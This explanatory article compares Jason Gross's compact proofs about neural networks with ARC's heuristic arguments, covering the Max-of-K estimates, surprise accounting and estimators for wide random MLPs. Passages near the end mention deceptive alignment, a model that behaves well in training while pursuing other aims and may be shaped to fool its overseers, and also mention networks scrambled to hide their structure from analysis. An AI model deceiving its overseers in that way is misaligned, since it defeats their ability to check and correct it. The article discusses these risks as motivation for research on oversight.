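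Gross was also using unfinished proofs as a guide for interpretability. At the time of the interview, he was advising a project on crosscoders, which are small networks trained to rewrite another network's activations, across all its layers at once, as combinations of a few "features". A proof based on a crosscoder would have to put an upper bound on how much the features affect each other, and then follow the remaining errors through the network. Gross expected the resulting bounds to be useless in practice. He considered the second step uninteresting because it mostly reflects the difference between worst-case and random errors, so he planned to skip it and measure only the interactions between features. Large interactions would show where the interpretation was missing something.

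His work has since moved towards proofs about programs. He told Filan that he and Rajashree Agrawal, a co-author of the Max-of-K paper, were founding a start-up to automate software verification with AI. By January 2026 the company, Theorem, had four people and had gone through the start-up programme Y Combinator, according to Huge Magazine (2026). He doesn't return to heuristic arguments in his Alignment Forum comments up to November 2025.

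## Does ARC see the relationship as Gross does?

ARC agrees with Gross about why proofs about networks become weak, but it has given up on proofs as a long-term goal for large networks. Jacob Hilton, now ARC's vice-president of research, explained this position in a June 2024 post published alongside the Max-of-K paper. In it, ARC calls the work on compact proofs a "useful springboard" towards alternatives, and provable guarantees for large networks "unworkable as a long-term goal".

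Hilton argues that a proof has to cover every way the parts of a network could interact, including ways incidental to the behaviour in question. He connects this to the wider difficulty in mathematics of proving a lack of structure. The outputs of good cryptographic hash functions (programs that scramble data irreversibly), like the digits of pi, look random, but he considers a proof that they lack structure out of reach.

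His example from interpretability is a pair of neurons in an image network, where an early curve detector feeds a later one. Researchers read the weights between the two and conclude that the first drives the second. A proof would also have to rule out an "anti-early curve detector" elsewhere that cancels the signal. Someone making a heuristic argument assumes there isn't one until somebody points it out.

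Gross made much the same point with his comparison to growth and poisons, and he doesn't expect useful proofs about large deployed models either. But he would change the network, or replace it with a program, until a proof becomes possible, while ARC would lower the standard of proof.

### ARC's estimate for Max-of-K

The Max-of-K task gave ARC a small model on which to compare the two standards. In *max of k Heuristic Estimator*, Gabriel Wu (2024) estimated the accuracy of such a model with a method that Hilton says "very roughly mirrors" the cubic proof. Wu approximates an error term that the proof bounds.

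For each possible largest number, the estimator works out how the attention scores are distributed, then how much attention the largest number receives, and then how much probability the model gives to the right answer. It summarises each distribution by ten values, the averages of its lowest tenth, its next tenth and so on. To combine two quantities, it assumes they are independent, combines all 100 pairs of values, sorts the results and averages them back down to ten.

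On a fully trained model, the true score was 0.99990 and the estimate was 0.99992. The cubic proof's bound is on average 4.6 percentage points below the true accuracy. The two results aren't fully comparable, because Wu's model takes ten numbers instead of four, its numbers are all different, and its score is the average probability given to the correct answer. The trained model is also an easy case, since a guess of 100% would have been off by only 0.01 percentage points.

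In a second, more informative test, Wu made 100 damaged copies of the trained model by adding random noise to every weight, then compared the estimates with scores measured on 10,000 samples. The estimates followed the measured scores but were about 2.5 points too high on average. Part of the excess seems to come from the coarse summaries, because using more than ten values consistently lowered the estimate. The estimator also ignores some dependencies. For instance, it treats the amounts of attention given to different numbers as independent, but they always add up to 1, so more attention to the largest number means less for the others.

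Wu's estimates were usually too high, which is the more dangerous kind of error for a safety claim. A proved lower bound can't be too high, so replacing the bound with an estimate gives up that guarantee.

The test also leaves open how to handle noise, the problem that weakens the shortest proofs. Wu multiplies out the matrices that produce the attention scores, so his calculation includes the noise in their product exactly. Like the cubic proof, his calculation saves computation on the ways that numbers in a sequence can combine, but not on the matrix multiplication.

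### Surprise accounting

Gross and his colleagues judge a proof by two separate measures, its length and its tightness. ARC's counterpart for heuristic arguments is surprise accounting, which expresses both measures in bits so that one can add them:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation

An event with probability p has a surprise of log₂(1/p) bits, so a fair coin landing heads has one bit. The first term corresponds to proof length and counts how many times the explanation "just worked out" for no apparent reason. The second corresponds to tightness and measures how unlikely the behaviour still is given the explanation.

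Hilton demonstrates this on a circuit with eight true-or-false inputs. The inputs go into two halves, each made of seven AND and OR gates with NOT gates on some of the connections. A final OR gate joins the halves. The circuit looks random, but it outputs TRUE for all 256 input combinations.

| What the explanation points out | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise given the explanation | Total |
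|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The pattern of NOT gates as well | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| The pattern of AND and OR gates as well | 23 | 0 | 23 |

With no explanation, each of the 256 outputs is as surprising as a coin flip. Noting that the final gate is an OR gate takes one bit. An OR gate outputs TRUE on three quarters of random inputs, so this reduces the surprise of each output to log₂(1/0.75), or about 0.415 bits.

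The NOT gates in the two halves match up in a regular way, which makes the halves tend to disagree. This raises the chance of TRUE only to 0.78125, which barely justifies the 15 extra bits. But wherever one half has an AND gate, the other has an OR gate. Together, the two patterns make one half the exact negation of the other, so the output has the form "X or not X", which is always true.

The last explanation is therefore a proof. In this sense a proof is a limiting case of a heuristic argument, one that attributes nothing to chance. ARC's requirement that estimators respect proofs gives a similar result for a brute-force proof. Hilton calls heuristic explanations "a natural extension of provable guarantees". A commenter on his *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* describes proof as "a maximally robust limit" of surprise accounting.

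However, the best explanation needn't be a proof. If the circuit computed a cryptographic hash function, Hilton wouldn't expect to do better than treating its output as random. Some surprise would remain, but an explanation that removed it would add more bits than it saved. Similarly, a table of memorised facts is a good enough explanation of a network if no other explanation has a lower total.

The totals depend on what counts as a typical circuit. Counting one bit for the OR gate assumes that AND and OR were the only options and equally likely, a choice Hilton has called somewhat arbitrary. Wu has not counted the bits for his Max-of-K estimate. His target is a total of about one bit for each of the model's roughly 8,500 parameters, and he strongly suspected that his argument exceeds it. So although the estimate is close to the true accuracy, it may not count as a good explanation by ARC's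 own measure.

### From proofs to sampling

By 2026, ARC was comparing its estimates with sampling rather than with proofs. Michael Winer, an ARC researcher, describes the change in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, published in mid-2026 as his own view, not the organisation's. The central idea is now the Matching Sampling Principle, which states that for any network architecture and any level of precision, some mechanistic estimator does at least as well as sampling on random networks with that architecture.

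ARC has shown this for one family of networks. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, study multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which alternate matrix multiplications with a nonlinearity such as ReLU. Given one particular network M with random weights, the task is to estimate

E[M(X)], where the inputs X follow a standard bell curve.

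The new method applies cumulant propagation, the technique from ARC's 2022 paper, one layer at a time. It never runs the network, whereas sampling would run it on many inputs and average the outputs. A matrix multiplication changes the averages, covariances and higher-order relations by an exact rule. The method replaces the nonlinearity with a short polynomial and drops relations above a chosen order.

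This only works if the estimator accounts for the right structure. Two different neurons in a wide random network are nearly uncorrelated, so approximating how they vary together does little harm. But each neuron is perfectly correlated with itself, and using the same approximation there causes an error that doesn't shrink as the network gets wider. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues therefore handle repeated neurons separately. When they removed this correction and a related one, the estimator's advantage over sampling disappeared.

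For a typical error of ε in a network of width n, sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε², and the new method takes time proportional to n/ε². The theorem covers polynomial nonlinearities, a fixed number of layers and errors no larger than about 1/n. In experiments with ReLUs at width 256, the method beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, its most detailed version did worse than sampling. These comparisons count arithmetic operations, and the current code often takes longer to run than sampling.

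The advantage is larger for rare events. Using about as much computation as it takes to draw 5,695 samples, the method estimated probabilities of around one in 570,000 to within 30%. That many samples would miss such an event about 99% of the time.

All of this applies to networks before training. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* describes its result as part of the "base case" of something like a proof by induction, and describes keeping the estimate accurate as training changes the weights as the much harder step. ARC is also studying tiny trained networks, with 8 to 1,408 parameters, in *AlgZoo*. It has also launched a public contest to improve the estimates for random networks.

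For trained networks, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues suggest treating the weights as a structured part, which training selected, plus a random part. This is close to Gross's picture of combining a proof about the structure with an estimate for the noise. But ARC would estimate the effect of both parts, so it would have no separate theorem that stays true if the estimate is wrong.

ARC's methods still use exact reasoning. In *Deduction-Projection Estimators for Understanding Neural Networks*, Gabriel Wu (2025) developed a general family of estimators that track activations through a network. ARC explains in *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* that these estimators perform one step of a computation exactly, then simplify the result before the next step. Cumulant propagation belongs to this family. Gross's version would use proof for some parts of the network and estimates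 for others, whereas these estimators alternate between deduction and approximation throughout.

### What ARC allows a sample to show

Winer admits that ARC has no clear definition of "mechanistic". Its working rule is that an estimator must never rely on the assumption that unexamined behaviour resembles examined behaviour. Under this rule, a low error on 100 random inputs is no reason to expect a low error on the rest. ARC is concerned about deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training while pursuing other aims, so its good behaviour on a sample could be misleading.

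The rule still permits random choices. Winer's example is the function λ, which is +1 for whole numbers with an even number of prime factors and −1 for the others. Suppose one wants its average over the numbers up to 2³⁰ and checks 1,000 of them at random, finding 520 values of +1 and 480 of −1. The sum is 40. The two estimates are

sampling: 40 / 1,000 = 0.04

mechanistic: 40 / 2³⁰ ≈ 0.00000004.

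The mechanistic estimator works on the assumption that λ is +1 about half the time and that its values are unrelated. It therefore counts the 1,000 known values and estimates zero for all the others.

That is a good estimate for λ, but the same procedure would do very badly on a function that is always +1. After 1,000 checks, sampling would give an average of 1, while the mechanistic estimate would be about 0.000001. ARC answers that such a strong regularity must have a reason, which somebody could give to the estimator as an argument.

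Winer doesn't discuss Gross's remedies for noise, but one can infer how the rule applies to them. The rule allows choosing matrix entries at random, as Filan proposed to Gross, but not concluding from them that most of the other entries are small too. The rule also covers objects derived from a model, so it applies even though the entries come from the weights and not from the model's outputs. An estimator that followed the rule would use the exact values of the computed entries and estimate the rest from the four matrices.

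ARC's estimate could be far off if ARC missed a pattern in the weights. Filan's sample would not depend on finding such patterns, but unlike ARC's estimate, it would reveal little about rare large entries, and ARC most wants to estimate rare failures.

ARC makes an exception for data from the outside world. No analysis of a network's weights could reveal how often people ask a chatbot for help with homework, so someone has to measure it. Winer considers this safe because, unless someone has tampered with the data, nothing has shaped the world to fool the model's overseers, whereas training may have shaped the model to do so.

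### Do logic and statistics combine?

One critic spent about three months on a work trial at ARC and left unconvinced that heuristic arguments could form a single system. The critic thought that ARC was trying to merge two separate things, chains of logic and statistical models, and that examples such as the twin primes gave no evidence that a merged system exists.

The critic later withdrew the blanket objection after a conversation with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. They came to accept that surprising behaviour in a circuit always has a reason, with some reasons logical and others statistical. For example, a circuit might output 1 only if one part finds a counterexample to a certain theorem or another part, which scrambles data like a hash function, produces 100 zeros in a row. Explaining why the output is practically always 0 requires a proof of the theorem and an estimate that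 the scrambler has a 2⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of producing those zeros.

The critic still thinks that each presumption of independence is a mathematical claim that needs its own justification, and that no theory of heuristic arguments will overcome cryptography. Someone could in principle scramble a network so thoroughly that its weights revealed nothing beyond its outputs. Winer accepts that this would defeat an analysis of the finished weights. ARC plans to watch training and record structure as it appears, before anything can hide it.

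The original objection is a smaller problem for Gross's reading than for ARC's ambition. Gross doesn't need a single language for proofs and estimates, because he could keep the theorem and the estimate of the noise separate. But he would still need a reason to trust the estimate, and the critic's point about independence applies there too.

### Can anyone find the explanations?

Surprise accounting scores explanations but doesn't produce them. The commenter on Hilton's post objected that it requires an existing interpretation, and doubted that a formal theory of good explanations would lead directly to a better version of proof or interpretability.

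David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC until January 2025, develops a related objection in a series of posts that ARC promoted on its site. Some of a network's behavior has no explanation inside the network. For example, a language model follows "Barack" with "Obama" because its training data did. But an explanation that also accepts "the model behaves well when asked to" as a brute fact is useless for safety. Matolcsi saw no good way to decide which facts to accept without explanation.

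He also worried about wasted effort. If a model knows that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but has no theory connecting the two, a search that rewards deeper explanations might use all its resources rediscovering gravity and never reach the reasoning that matters for deception. He put the chance that ARC's full plan would work at about zero, and said his colleagues usually put it at 10–20%.

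Christiano, who returned to ARC in 2026 as executive director, replied that the plan had changed. ARC now aims to explain everything that is purely a matter of computation, and to take only facts about the data as given. One explanation, roughly as large as the network, would describe the structure that training put into the network, and the estimator would handle unstructured details by computing for longer. This approach replaces the earlier idea of a search that decides which details deserve an explanation.

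This answers the worry about priorities with a more ambitious target, which ARC hasn't yet reached for trained networks. Winer writes that ARC doesn't fully understand "a single non-trivial problem" of turning structure into advice for an estimator. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano (2026) thinks explanations very likely exist, but puts the chance that finding them is tractable at "less than 50-50". He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. If the approach fails, he thinks there is a good chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.
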